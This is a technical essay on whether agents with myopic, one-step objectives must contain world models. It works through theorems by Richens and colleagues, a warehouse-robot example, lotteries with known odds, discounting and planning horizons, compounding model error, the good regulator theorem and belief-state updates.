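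Even a robot that always goes left from the aisle provides information about its environment if it is optimal at every myopic goal. Left must then be at least as good as right both for reaching any target set and for ending up outside it, so the two actions must have the same chance of reaching that set. Since this holds for every target set, left and right must have identical effects from the aisle. A constant policy can be optimal for one goal in an ordinary environment, but it can be optimal for all myopic goals only where the choice of action makes no difference.

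Richens and colleagues conclude that no procedure can "even partially determine" the transition probabilities from the policy. This is true of guaranteed bounds, but an observer's best guess can improve. Suppose again that, for each action separately, the observer starts by treating every split of probability among the shelf, the dock and getting stuck as equally likely. The expected chance of reaching the shelf is one third for both actions. Learning only that left is the better way to the shelf raises the estimate to 0.47 for left and lowers it to 0.20 for right. Any true value remains possible, and in warehouse B the observer's estimate for left would move away from the true value.

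Whether this information counts as a model depends on the definition. Zhu notes that "even action policies can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world". A myopic agent's table could qualify by that looser standard. But a table of best actions doesn't give the probability of any outcome, so it can't be a world model in the sense of the theorems.

### When the policy is a world model after all

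In some environments, knowing which action is best amounts to knowing what every action does. Suppose the robot has four buttons, and an observer knows that each button always takes it to a different one of the four states, but not which button leads where. If the observer asks the robot to be at the dock on the next step and it presses the third button, that button must lead to the dock. By asking for each destination from each state, the observer learns the whole transition function.

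The policy gives the button for each destination. This is the inverse of the transition function, so the two contain the same information. An agent cannot be optimal at one-step goals here without an exact implicit world model, so a myopic objective does not remove the need to predict the environment.

This doesn't contradict Theorem 2, because the observer's prior knowledge rules out the environments the proof depends on. But that knowledge has to be quite specific. If two buttons led to the dock, the robot might use only one of them, and the observer wouldn't learn where the other led. If no button led to the dock, the robot could press anything when asked to go there. And if the buttons sometimes failed, but the observer didn't know how often, the policy would show only which button was most likely to work.

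The buttons don't have to be perfectly reliable. If the observer knew that each button worked 90% of the time and that the failures were spread evenly over the other destinations, the policy would again determine every probability. A myopic policy leaves out the sizes of the probabilities, so it can be enough to know the sizes in advance and use the policy to match them to actions.

Software and board games are often close to the first case because a command or move usually has one result. "No world model needed" would be a misleading summary of Theorem 2 for an agent that must hit any reachable target in such a setting.

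### The size of the table

The proof shows that a table of best actions is enough, but not that storing one is practical. An environment with |S| states has 2^|S| target sets, and the table needs an entry for each set in every state. For the environment in Richens and colleagues' experiments, which had 20 states and five actions, a complete table would have 1,048,576 entries per state, or almost 21 million in total. The environment's transition function has at most 1,900 independent probabilities, and fewer in practice because each action had no more than five possible outcomes.

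With those probabilities, an agent can choose the best action for any target set, even one it has never practised, by adding up each action's chances of reaching the states in the set and picking the action with the largest total. An agent that fills in a table one entry at a time has to learn the answer for each set separately. A learner with limited memory or experience might therefore acquire a world model because it takes less of either than the table would, even though its objective doesn't require one.

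The table is much smaller if the goals are less varied. If every goal names a single state, the same environment needs only 400 entries, one for each pair of starting state and target. This table is more compact than a list of probabilities, and each entry only identifies one of five actions.

The robot could also handle all target sets compactly without storing probabilities. In the aisle, it could store a score of 4 for the shelf, −5 for the dock and 1 for getting stuck, then add up the scores of the target states and go left if the total was positive. For "shelf or dock" the total is −1, so it would go right, which is correct in both warehouses. With more than two actions, it could keep a set of scores for each action and choose the action with the highest total. This takes about as much storage as the transition function, but the scores contain no estimate of how likely any outcome is.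 The need for compactness is a good reason to expect the robot to store something more organised than a giant table, but it might store only relative scores.

### "Need not learn" and "will not learn"

On their conference poster, Richens and colleagues summarise Theorem 2 by saying that myopic agents "do not need to learn world models". That is accurate for the goals the theorem covers. In the paper, they add that world models become necessary only for agents with multiple sub-goals and multi-step horizons, which goes further than the proof. The theorem covers only one class of one-step tasks, in which the agent aims for a set of states, so other one-step tasks could still require probabilities.

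The paper's lay summary has the opposite problem when it states that "agents can't do things unless they learn an accurate model of the task". Theorem 2 is a counterexample. Hitting any target set with the best achievable probability is doing something, and a robot could do it in both warehouses with the same table of lefts and rights.

However, the theorem doesn't show how an agent would get such a table. A designer could supply it, but a learning agent has to find out which actions are best. An obvious way is to try each action many times and count the results. These counts give estimates of the transition probabilities, so an agent that learns this way acquires a world model while building its table, whether or not it keeps the model afterwards.

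This is more pronounced when two actions are almost equally good. In warehouse B, the robot gets stuck 94% of the time after going left and 93% of the time after going right. It would have to try each action about 4,900 times to separate these two frequencies by two standard errors. By then, its estimates of both probabilities would typically be within 0.004 of the truth. A much rougher world model would need far less data. So a ranking of actions can be harder to learn than the probabilities, even though it contains less information.

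Other learning methods make an action more likely after a success and less likely after a failure, without keeping count of how often it works. An agent trained this way could learn to make the right choices without recording the probabilities, or it could still develop a model if that helped it deal with many targets at once.

As with Theorem 1, we can't tell from the policy which of these happened. So Theorem 2 is no evidence that a particular myopic agent lacks a world model.

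## What changes as the horizon grows

An agent with a one-step objective need not contain a world model, but an agent competent at a wide range of deep goals must contain one. Adding sub-goals, allowing more time and giving more weight to later rewards all lengthen an agent's horizon, but they have different effects on what the agent must know about its environment. Allowing more time sometimes has no effect on what it must know.

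### Adding sub-goals

The guarantee in Theorem 1 tightens gradually as goal depth increases. The table gives the largest possible error for a transition with probability 0.5, where the bound is loosest.

| Goal depth | Attempts at the transition | Error bound, δ = 0 | Error bound, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.58 |
| 11 | 5 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| 51 | 25 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 201 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
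| 501 | 250 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 2,001 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Any bound of 0.5 or above is useless, because a constant guess of 0.5 does as well. The bound becomes useful for an optimal agent as soon as the goals include more than one attempt, but for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 it becomes useful only beyond depth 21.

The bound depends on depth n and failure rate δ only through the product (n − 1)(1 − δ). An agent with δ = 0.9 may be only a tenth as likely to succeed as an optimal agent, and it needs about ten times the depth for the same guarantee. Richens and colleagues point out that for any failure rate below 1, enough depth makes the recovered model arbitrarily accurate. But the agent would have to stay within that failure rate for every goal up to that depth, which Lu and colleagues argued gets harder as goals get deeper.

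Depth matters because small mistakes add up. Suppose the true probability is 0.5, but the robot acts as if it were 0.55. With five attempts, it still never takes the worse side of a bet, so its mistake costs nothing. With 100 attempts, it expects 55 successes instead of 50. For k = 52 it therefore bets on "more than 52", which wins only 31% of the time, while the other side wins 69%. The mistake shifts the expected count in proportion to the number of attempts, but the random spread of the count grows only with the square root of that number. (For δ = 0, the bound is exactly one standard deviation of the fraction of attempts that succeed.)

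For a good agent, the error is usually smaller than the table's bound. An optimal agent with 100 attempts, for example, switches sides within one success of the mean, so the error is at most 0.01 rather than 0.05. Richens and colleagues show that at large depths, the error for an optimal agent shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A small failure rate δ adds an error that shrinks more slowly, in proportion to δ/√n.

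The number of goals also increases with depth. Cifuentes notes that it grows doubly exponentially with the depth n. The simplified version with streaks of successes and failures needs only exponentially many goals, and its error shrinks as (log n)/n. An agent that handles every goal of depth 51 is therefore much more versatile, as well as more far-sighted, than one that handles every goal of depth 1.

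### Allowing more time

A goal of depth 1 can take a long time to achieve. "Reach the dock eventually" has depth 1 even if the trip takes a million steps, and neither theorem shows whether such a goal requires a world model.

The proof of Theorem 1 suggests an answer, though. Every state is reachable from every other and there is no deadline, so an agent that moves at random reaches any chosen state with probability 1. It is therefore optimal for every goal of the form "eventually reach s", even though it ignores everything it observes. Theorem 1 assumes a deterministic policy, but the robot could get the same result by trying every possible sequence of lefts and rights in turn.

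In an example from Cifuentes, the transition probabilities matter only once the goal includes a deadline. An agent moves along a line of five positions. Each move can fail, and a successful move off either end takes the agent back to the middle. If the goal is to reach the middle eventually, two quite different policies both succeed with probability 1, as long as no move is certain to fail. If the goal is to reach either end and then be in the middle *on the next step*, the agent gets only one try at the last move. It should go to the left end if moves to the left are more reliable and to the right end otherwise. This goal has depth 2, and its difficulty comes entirely from the sub-goal with a deadline.

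Richens and colleagues left out goals with exact timings, such as reaching a state in precisely three steps, because these would require a high degree of control over the environment. Any deadline would make aimless wandering a poor strategy, and so would a discount factor, which makes rewards worth less the later they arrive.

### Giving more weight to later rewards

Researchers often translate a discount factor γ into a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) worked out how the horizon affects the range of policies an agent might adopt. They fixed the states, the actions and the expected reward for each action in each state, then counted the policies that would be optimal for at least one possible transition function.

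At γ = 0, there is exactly one optimal policy, provided no state has two actions tied for the highest reward. The agent takes the action with the highest reward in each state, and it can find that action in the reward table without knowing where any action leads.

As γ increases, more policies are optimal in at least one environment, and no policy loses this property. For example, suppose a policy is optimal in some environment for γ = 0.5, and consider a slower version of that environment, which stays in its current state with probability 8/9 at each step and otherwise moves on as before. Every policy is worth exactly five times as much to an agent with γ = 0.9 in the slower environment as to an agent with γ = 0.5 in the original. The ranking of policies is therefore unchanged, and the same policy is still optimal.

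If the best available reward differs between at least two states, then for some γ below 1, at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies are each optimal in some environment, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With 20 states and five actions, that is about 3.8 trillion policies, or one twenty-fifth of the total. The proof uses an environment in which the agent can never leave either of two states, one of which offers a higher reward than the other. In every other state, the policy's chosen action leads to the higher-reward state and all other actions lead to the lower-reward one. If γ is close enough to 1, following the policy is then optimal even if its first action gives a low reward. Such an environment exists for every choice of actions in the other |S|−2 states, which gives the bound.

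### Planning with an inaccurate model

This count explains why an agent with a long-term objective may do better by planning as if its horizon were shorter. When an agent estimates the transition function from limited experience, its estimate includes chance patterns in the sample. With a large γ, the agent has many policies to choose from and may overfit by picking one that exploits those patterns. With γ = 0 and a known reward table, errors in the estimate do no harm because the agent doesn't use it. But the agent also ignores everything its actions lead to, and may lose far more reward that way than it would by overfitting.

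Jiang and colleagues expressed this trade-off as a bound on the loss, meaning the largest amount by which the chosen policy falls short of the best one from any starting state. Let Γ be the discount factor of the real task, γ the one used for planning, and R the largest possible reward. The agent has observed the result of each action in each state D times, and N is the number of policies that are possible at γ. Then, with probability at least 1 − q,

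loss ≤ R(Γ − γ) / ((1 − Γ)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) √( log(2|S||A|N/q) / 2D ).

The first term is the loss from short-sighted planning, which falls to zero as γ approaches Γ. The second is the loss from the model's inaccuracy, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. The best γ is therefore usually an intermediate value, and it rises as data accumulates.

The bound is more informative about the direction of the effect than about its size. For Γ = 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100 times the largest reward, but at γ = 0.9 the bound's first term alone is already 90 times that reward.

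Jiang and colleagues found a large effect in experiments on 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions. They gave a planner between five and 50 short runs of random experience in each environment. The real task had Γ = 0.99, but the best discount factor for planning averaged no more than about 0.65. It rose with the amount of data, both on average and in nearly every environment. In practice, an agent can choose γ by cross-validation, planning on one part of its data and testing the resulting policy on a model built from the rest. This came close to the best fixed γ at every sample size.

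The same pattern appeared for planning depth. In a larger problem, the planner had an accurate simulator but could sample only a limited number of possible futures. An intermediate depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000. Planning fewer steps ahead can therefore help even when the simulator is perfect, if the planner can't sample enough possible futures.

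Later work by Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, assumed an accurate model and identified features of the rewards and dynamics that limit the loss from a short horizon. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, combined that approach with the effects of limited data. One of the features Jiang, Singh and Tewari identified is how much the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state. If it can't change them at all, planning with γ = 0 loses nothing, because the agent's actions don't affect its future states. The proof of Theorem 2 uses such an environment.

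Lefebvre and Durand also found that short horizons hurt performance less when an agent can't see the full state. In 10,000 random ten-state environments, they merged the states into fewer and fewer distinguishable observations. As they did so, the discount factor beyond which the best policy stopped changing tended to fall, and when every state looked the same, γ = 0 was enough. They then trained agents to balance a pole on a cart. The largest discount factor worked best with clean sensors, but smaller ones could do better when the sensors were slightly noisy. No agent learned the task with very noisy sensors.

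*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) points out that lowering γ doesn't work when the task is long and rewards are rare, as when an agent has to reach a distant goal. A myopic agent would see no reward for any action until it was one step away from the goal. But as the horizon grows in these tasks, the link between the goal and the right action becomes harder to detect, and the policy starts to rely on irrelevant features of the state instead of on the goal.

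### How errors build up over many steps

To look far ahead, a planner usually feeds a one-step model its own predictions, so each error distorts the input to the next step. How fast the errors grow depends on the environment. If no one-step prediction is wrong by more than ε, a standard bound on the error after K steps is

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(K−1)),

where L is the most by which the environment can stretch a small difference between two states in one step. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) notes that this grows in proportion to K when L = 1 and exponentially when L is larger, as it typically is for chaotic systems or robots handling objects. With ε = 0.01 and 20 steps, the bound is 0.20 for L = 1 but 1.87 for L = 1.2. In an environment that shrinks differences, with L = 0.8, it never exceeds 0.05.

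Measured error growth also varies. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four learned models on simple physical tasks. One, MoSim, was fairly accurate over short horizons, but its error grew exponentially with the horizon, while the other three deteriorated much less. On a task with a spinning object, the error eventually fell, probably because the object came to rest and its state became easy to predict.

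Errors in predicted states also harm a plan more than errors in predicted rewards. According to *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026), errors in the transition model can distort the estimated total reward in proportion to the square of the horizon, while errors in the reward model only add up step by step. If the error in the predicted state starts at zero and grows by one unit per step, it sums to 45 units over ten steps and 4,950 over 100. Over a single step it sums to zero, because the planner already knows its current state. A planner with a horizon of one therefore still needs to predict reward accurately, but errors in predicted states can't mislead it.

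One way to avoid the build-up is to predict the state K steps ahead directly, given the whole sequence of actions. *Beyond Myopic World Models* says that this only moves the difficulty, since a long-range prediction can be much harder to learn. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviewed this and other remedies, such as regularly correcting the simulation with real observations, and concluded that none eliminates the problem.

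A robot can limit the effect of model error by replanning after every step, so that it never has to rely on the far end of its simulation. This is one reason short searches with learned models often suffice. In *HaM-World* (2026), the best planning depth was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks tested. At 20 steps, returns on three of the tasks were 9% to 86% lower than at the system's usual depth of 6. Model error may not be the only cause, because the planner spread the same number of samples over longer sequences.

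The right planning depth can also differ within one environment. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) gave an agent a model of a four-room maze that was perfect in three rooms and completely wrong in the fourth. Learning failed when the agent simulated a fixed number of steps everywhere. Their method estimated how much error would accumulate from each state and relied on longer simulations only where the model was good. It worked better than both fixed-depth simulation and learning without a model.

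However, longer simulations can also help. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) trained agents from a fixed set of recorded data, using simulated runs that were often 64 to 512 steps long. Versions with short runs failed because they badly overestimated future rewards. After a short run, the agent has to rely on its value function to estimate the remaining rewards, and that estimate can be less accurate than the model's predictions. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the estimate keeps 90% of its full weight after ten steps but less than 1% after 512. Ni and colleagues ended a run early when several separately trained models disagreed about what would happen next.

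*Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) likewise found that longer simulated runs produced better robot policies within the range tested, but the quality of the model also mattered a great deal. When the researchers replayed 100-step recordings through a rival type of model, its predictions began to drift at about step 50 in several cases. By step 100 they were badly corrupted in all three recordings of the longest tasks. So a longer horizon helps as long as the model is more reliable than whatever the agent would otherwise use.

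### How much one policy reveals

Jiang and colleagues' count implies that a policy for γ = 0 contains no information about the transition function, because only one policy is possible. Harwood and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Their figure for a single reward function, n log₂ m bits for n states and m actions, holds even at a horizon of one. For 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits.

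The two results differ in what the agent is rewarded for. In Jiang and colleagues' result, the reward depends on the action, so a warehouse robot rewarded for going left, wherever it ends up, would go left in every warehouse. Harwood and colleagues instead reward the resulting state. A robot rewarded for arriving at the shelf has to go whichever way is more likely to lead there, so its choice depends on the warehouse. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their result is limited to a fixed reward table. If the table could change along with the transition function, every policy could be optimal at every γ. A table of expected rewards does change with the transition function when the reward depends on where an action leads.

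The proof by Harwood and colleagues shows why the length of the horizon doesn't affect the result. If you swap the effects of two actions in one state of any environment, the best policy for the new environment is the old one with those two actions swapped in that state. Every policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of all possible environments, and ties are rare enough to ignore. Learning which of the mⁿ policies is optimal then provides log₂(mⁿ) bits, whether the agent adds up rewards over one step or forever.

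A one-step horizon requires the extra condition that the agent might start in any state. If the robot always started in the aisle and only its first step counted, its choices at the dock or the shelf would not affect its score and would reveal nothing. With two or more steps, it might reach any of these places before its last move, so its choices in each place can affect its score.

Forty-six bits is very little next to the transition function's 1,900 free probabilities, because specifying even one of them exactly would take infinitely many bits. A longer horizon doesn't help, because there are only 5²⁰ deterministic policies that respond to the current state alone, and identifying one of them can't provide more than 46 bits. (Harwood and colleagues leave policies with memory, random choices or less than optimal performance to future work.)

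These 46 bits are compatible with Theorem 2 because they come from comparisons between actions. Suppose you know nothing about two coins, and someone tells you that the first is more likely to land heads than the second. This is exactly one bit of information, because it rules out half of all possible pairs of probabilities. But the first coin could still have almost any chance of landing heads. In the same way, a myopic policy can rule out nearly all possible environments and still leave every individual probability open.

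Extending the horizon for a single reward leaves the total information for the entire environment at 46 bits, but deeper goals can reveal more. With 100 attempts, the bets in Theorem 1 give an optimal agent 101 possible places to switch sides, so they can reveal up to 6.7 bits about *each* transition. More attempts raise that limit.

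## One-step tasks that still require predictions

The bets in the proof of Theorem 1 take many steps to settle, but others settle in one. An agent that cares only about its next outcome may still have to know a probability to choose well if one of its options has known odds. The same can happen when the agent can't see which state it is in. Theorem 2 covers neither case, because its observer knows none of the odds and its agent sees its state.

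### A lever with known odds

Suppose the warehouse aisle also has a lever, with a dial showing a number λ that the observer sets. Pulling the lever puts the robot at the shelf with probability λ. The robot's goal is to be at the shelf on the next step. Going right is never worthwhile, because left is the better way to the shelf in both warehouses.

In warehouse A, going left reaches the shelf 60% of the time, so an optimal robot goes left when the dial shows less than 0.60 and pulls the lever when it shows more. In warehouse B, going left works only 5% of the time, so the robot switches at 0.05. At any setting between the two, the robot should go left in A and pull the lever in B, so no single policy is optimal in both. Knowing that left is better than right doesn't tell the robot whether left is better than a 30% chance. The setting at which the robot switches equals the probability that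 going left reaches the shelf, and the observer can find it as precisely as the dial allows.

Theorem 2 still holds, even though the lever is an ordinary action and "be at the shelf on the next step" is an ordinary myopic goal, because the observer knows two things that the theorem doesn't assume. It knows the lever's odds, and it knows that turning the dial doesn't affect where left leads. Without the lever's odds, the observer would learn only whether left was more or less likely to succeed than the lever. The earlier method of disguising one environment as another, by mixing in outcomes that don't depend on the action, no longer works because it would also change the lever's odds.

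Earlier, the robot could handle every target set with a few relative scores that contained no probability estimates. With the lever, it needs a cut-off, however little its designer wants to store. The correct cut-off in warehouse A is 0.60.

Ordinary decisions often require a prediction even when only the next step matters. For example, a technician may have to choose between attempting a repair and sending the machine to a workshop that fixes 90% of the machines it receives. Even if the technician cares only about whether this machine gets fixed, they need to know whether their own attempt is more than 90% likely to work.

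### Payoffs, prices and known odds

Higher stakes alone don't have this effect. Suppose the observer can attach any payoff to each outcome, such as 5 for the shelf, 1 for the dock and −10 for getting stuck. The advantage of left over right in warehouse A is then

0.4 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = 0.5.

In warehouse B the advantage is 0.05, because each difference between the actions is a tenth as large. The two advantages have the same sign whatever the payoffs, so the robot makes the same choices in both warehouses.

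A penalty for going left does separate A from B. If reaching the shelf gives a reward of 1 and going left carries a penalty of 0.1, going left is worthwhile in A, where it adds 0.4 to the chance of reaching the shelf, but not in B, where it adds 0.04. By varying the penalty, the observer can measure the difference between the two actions.

But that difference is still not a probability. In a third warehouse, left leads to the shelf, the dock and being stuck with probabilities 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, and right with probabilities 0.10, 0.75 and 0.15. The differences between left and right are the same as in warehouse A, so the robot makes the same choices in both warehouses at every price and every set of payoffs. A lever set to 0.55 distinguishes the two warehouses. These results follow from the arithmetic of expected payoffs, and the table lists them for a choice between two actions.

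| What the observer can vary | What the choices of an optimal one-step agent determine |
|---|---|
| The set of target states | Which action is more likely to reach each set |
| The payoff for each outcome | The differences between the actions, up to a common scale |
| Payoffs, and a price for one action | The differences between the actions |
| The odds of a known lottery | The probabilities themselves |

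### Recovering a probability from many bets

Nayebi proved how accurately bets of this kind reveal a probability when the agent is imperfect. A *test* consists of a fixed sequence of actions, which may be a single action, and an event that may or may not follow. In a fair bet, the agent just says whether the event will happen. As the earlier example of the hidden coin showed, even perfect answers to fair bets reveal only which side of one half a probability lies on. Nayebi therefore has the agent choose between the event and a lottery, and repeats this for K lotteries with evenly spaced odds:

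λₖ = (k − ½)/K, for k = 1, …, K.

The estimate p̂ is the fraction of lotteries that the agent turns down in favour of the event. (If the agent randomises, its probability of turning down each lottery counts instead.) Suppose that, on average over all these bets, the agent's chance of winning falls short of the best achievable chance by a fraction δ̄. Then

average of (p̂ − p)² ≤ 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

The last term comes from the gaps between the lotteries. For an optimal agent it is the only term, so the typical error is at most 1/(2K). A single lottery has odds of 0.5 and gives a bound of 0.5, which is no better than a constant guess. Ten lotteries have odds of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The robot in warehouse A turns down six of them, which gives an estimate of exactly 0.6. In warehouse B, the true probability equals the lowest odds, 0.05, so the robot can accept or turn down that lottery,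 and the estimate is either 0 or 0.1. Either estimate is wrong by 0.05, the maximum under the bound.

The term 2δ̄ is more demanding. If the agent falls short by 2% on average, the guarantee allows a typical error of 0.2, no matter how many lotteries the observer uses. Guaranteeing a typical error of 0.05 requires an average shortfall of about 0.1%.

This is because a wrong estimate rarely leads to a much worse choice. Suppose the robot in warehouse A acts as if left worked 70% of the time. It chooses wrongly only when the dial is between 0.6 and 0.7, and there its chance of success falls by 0.05 on average. Over all settings of the dial, the fall is only 0.005. In general, an error of e in the estimate lowers the chance of success by e²/2, so a robot can be nearly optimal even when its estimate is noticeably wrong.

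However, the cost never quite disappears. Suppose the robot has to commit to a cut-off c before it sees the dial, and every setting is equally likely. Its chance of success is

pc + (1 − c²)/2,

which is highest when c = p. Statisticians reward honest forecasters with scoring rules of the same quadratic form, and Nayebi notes that the bets are related to such rules. A one-step objective can therefore reward an accurate probability as directly as a forecasting contest does.

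Even exact transition probabilities don't always determine what would have happened if the robot had gone the other way. Suppose it has a 50% chance of getting stuck on either of two routes. If it got stuck because of a fault in the robot, it would have got stuck on the other route too. If it got stuck because someone had blocked one of the routes at random, the other route would have been clear. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases. Nayebi uses a similar pair of models to show that recovering the transition function doesn't in general settle such counterfactual questions.

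### What the long tasks in Theorem 1 are for

Nayebi remarks that one-attempt goals don't require accurate modelling. This is compatible with the result for K lotteries because those one-attempt goals are fair bets. Nayebi's version of Theorem 1 has an error bound with a term of at least 1/√n for n attempts. At n = 1 that term is at least 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Adding lotteries at other odds makes one attempt enough to require accurate modelling.

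More attempts serve the same purpose as more lotteries. Consider the choice between "at most five of ten attempts reach the shelf" and "more than five do". The two sides are equally likely when each attempt succeeds with a probability of about 0.55, so a robot that correctly picks "more than five" has in effect judged its chance to be above 0.55. As k runs from 0 to 9, the ten-attempt goals compare the unknown probability with roughly

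0.07, 0.16, 0.26, 0.36, 0.45, 0.55, 0.64, 0.74, 0.84 and 0.93.

Ten levers, with odds from 0.05 to 0.95, would ask almost the same questions.

The long tasks in Theorem 1 are therefore mainly a way to create comparisons at known odds. Richens and colleagues allow no outside lotteries, so they build the comparisons from repetitions of the transition. The robot doesn't need foresight in the usual sense, such as avoiding a move now that would spoil a later one. In their simplified procedure, the first question involves a single attempt and compares p only with 1 − p. Narrowing the range further requires longer streaks.

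Task length still matters in practice because long tasks create such comparisons without anyone arranging them. Suppose the robot can succeed by reaching the shelf either three times in a row going left or once going right. In warehouse A, going left three times is the better option, with a 0.216 chance of success against 0.20. In warehouse B, it is far worse, with a chance of about 1 in 8,000 against 1 in 100. A robot that knew only which action was better for each target could not tell which option to take. An agent with many long tasks will face choices like this all the time, whereas an agent with one-step tasks faces them only if its surroundings include something like a lottery, a price or a sure payment.

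### Savage's derivation of beliefs from choices

Savage's theorem does not require long tasks to compare how likely events are, because it starts from preferences between bets. If an agent would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, it treats the first event as more likely. This only ranks events, so Savage needed a way to turn the ranking into numerical probabilities. One of his axioms ensures that the agent can divide the world into as many small, roughly equally likely events as the argument requires.

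Coin tosses are a convenient source of events with known probabilities. Ten tosses of a fair coin have 1,024 equally likely sequences. A robot that estimates a 60% chance of reaching the shelf by going left would rather bet on that than on the tosses producing one of 614 chosen sequences, but it would prefer the coin bet if it covered 615. Its probability is therefore between 0.5996 and 0.6006. Each bet is a single choice with nothing to plan for afterwards.

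Savage's method assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent, whereas Theorem 1 assumes that the agent succeeds. According to Richens and colleagues, most current AI systems don't satisfy Savage's axioms.

### The good regulator theorem and its repair

The oldest theorem about control and models also concerns one-step tasks. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be "isomorphic" with the system it controls, meaning that it has the same structure. Their regulator makes a single choice and succeeds or fails at once, so if the claim were true in the usual sense of "model", myopic agents would need models too.

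In Conant and Ashby's setting, a regulator responds to a system's state, and the state and response together determine an outcome. The regulator aims to make the outcome as predictable as possible, which they measure by its entropy. As Wentworth (2021) explains in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a regulator that sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another from the same state could lower the entropy by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore produces one outcome for each state. Any randomness left in its actions is unnecessary, so the simplest optimal regulator uses a fixed rule to pick its action from the system's state. Conant and Ashby call that rule a model.

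Wentworth objects that this is a very weak sense of "model". The proof assumes the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, so a device that merely copied the state to its output could count as a model of it. Predictable outcomes also needn't be good. A warehouse robot that got stuck every time would have an outcome with zero entropy. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* reports that the original paper has over 1,700 citations and that people still debate whether it establishes the claim in its title.

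Wentworth's repair adds a delay and a choice of games. The regulator first receives some data about the system and decides what to remember. Later it receives a second piece of information, which determines the game it has to play, and then it acts once. Wentworth assumes that

- the regulator plays every game optimally;
- it has to carry information from the first stage to the second;
- it remembers as little as it can without losing performance;
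- the games are varied enough that, whenever two sets of data support different conclusions about the system, the best play differs in at least one game.

Under these conditions, what the regulator remembers must be equivalent to the *posterior*, the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the system's possible states after seeing the data. If two sets of data lead to different posteriors, the best play differs in at least one game, so the regulator's memory has to differ. If they lead to the same posterior, the best play is the same in every game, so a regulator that remembers as little as possible won't distinguish them.

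The robot acts for only one step with or without the lever, but what it must remember depends on the variety of games. Suppose it reads a log of earlier trips, from which a perfect reasoner would conclude that it is in warehouse A with probability q and in B otherwise. It then has to throw the log away and keep only a note. If every later goal names a set of target states, the same table of lefts and rights works in both warehouses, so the note can be blank. With the lever, going left succeeds with probability 0.05 + 0.55q. The right cut-off is different for each value of q, so the note has to record q.

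In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) accept that artificial life research has produced many systems that do their jobs with no apparent model, which suggests that Conant and Ashby's theorem doesn't easily generalise. They prove instead that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as if it had a model. This doesn't establish what the regulator itself must store, so it doesn't help to decide whether a myopic agent needs a model in Wentworth's stronger sense.

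### Acting without seeing the state

Hidden states can make a one-step agent depend on transition probabilities even when it isn't choosing between lotteries. If the robot doesn't know where it is, it has to work out where its earlier actions have probably taken it before it can pick the best next one.

The *belief state* is the set of probabilities that an agent should assign to the hidden states, given everything it has observed. After action a and observation o, the standard update is

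b′(s′) = O(o|s′) · Σₛ P(s′|s,a) b(s) / Z.

Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, O(o|s′) is the chance of the observation in state s′, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The sum contains the transition function P(s′|s,a), so an agent can't do this update without a world model.

Suppose the warehouse lights fail just before the robot goes left from the aisle. The robot has a bump sensor, which goes off 80% of the time when the robot is stuck and 10% of the time at the shelf or the dock. This time the sensor does not go off. The robot can either grab a box, which works only at the shelf, or call for help, which works only if it is stuck.

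| Warehouse | Stage | Shelf | Dock | Stuck | Best next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | After going left | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | |
| A | After the silence | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.05 | Grab |
| B | After going left | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 | |
| B | After the silence | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.78 | Call for help |

The robot has done the same thing and heard nothing in both warehouses, yet its best next action differs between them, even though its objective covers only one step. An agent with a myopic objective can ignore the distant future, but it may still need information about the past to choose its next action.

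Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* calls an agent of this kind a "model-based reflex agent". The agent keeps an estimate of the current state, which it constantly updates using a world model, meaning knowledge of how the world changes and what its own actions do. It then picks its next action by simple rules of the form "if the state is this, do that", without simulating any future actions. One of the book's examples is a driver changing lanes, who has to keep track of cars that are out of view.

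A designer who knew the warehouse could again avoid storing a model by listing rules such as "after left and then silence, grab". But the designer would need the transition probabilities to write those rules. The list would also grow quickly if the robot spent long in the dark, since it would need an entry for every sequence of actions and sensor readings.

The blind wandering that Cifuentes found sufficient for the goals in Theorem 1 is no use here, because a one-step goal has a deadline.

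### What the memory has to keep apart

Nayebi also proved how much an agent loses if its memory treats two different pasts as the same. Suppose the two warehouses look identical inside, but the robot passes a sign at the entrance identifying the warehouse. Later, in the aisle, someone asks it to bet on whether going left will end at the shelf. The right answer is yes in A and no in B.

A robot that has forgotten the sign must answer the same way in both warehouses. Its best option is to always say no. This is optimal in B, but in A it wins 40% of the time instead of 60%, a shortfall of one third. If the two warehouses are equally common, the robot's average shortfall is one sixth.

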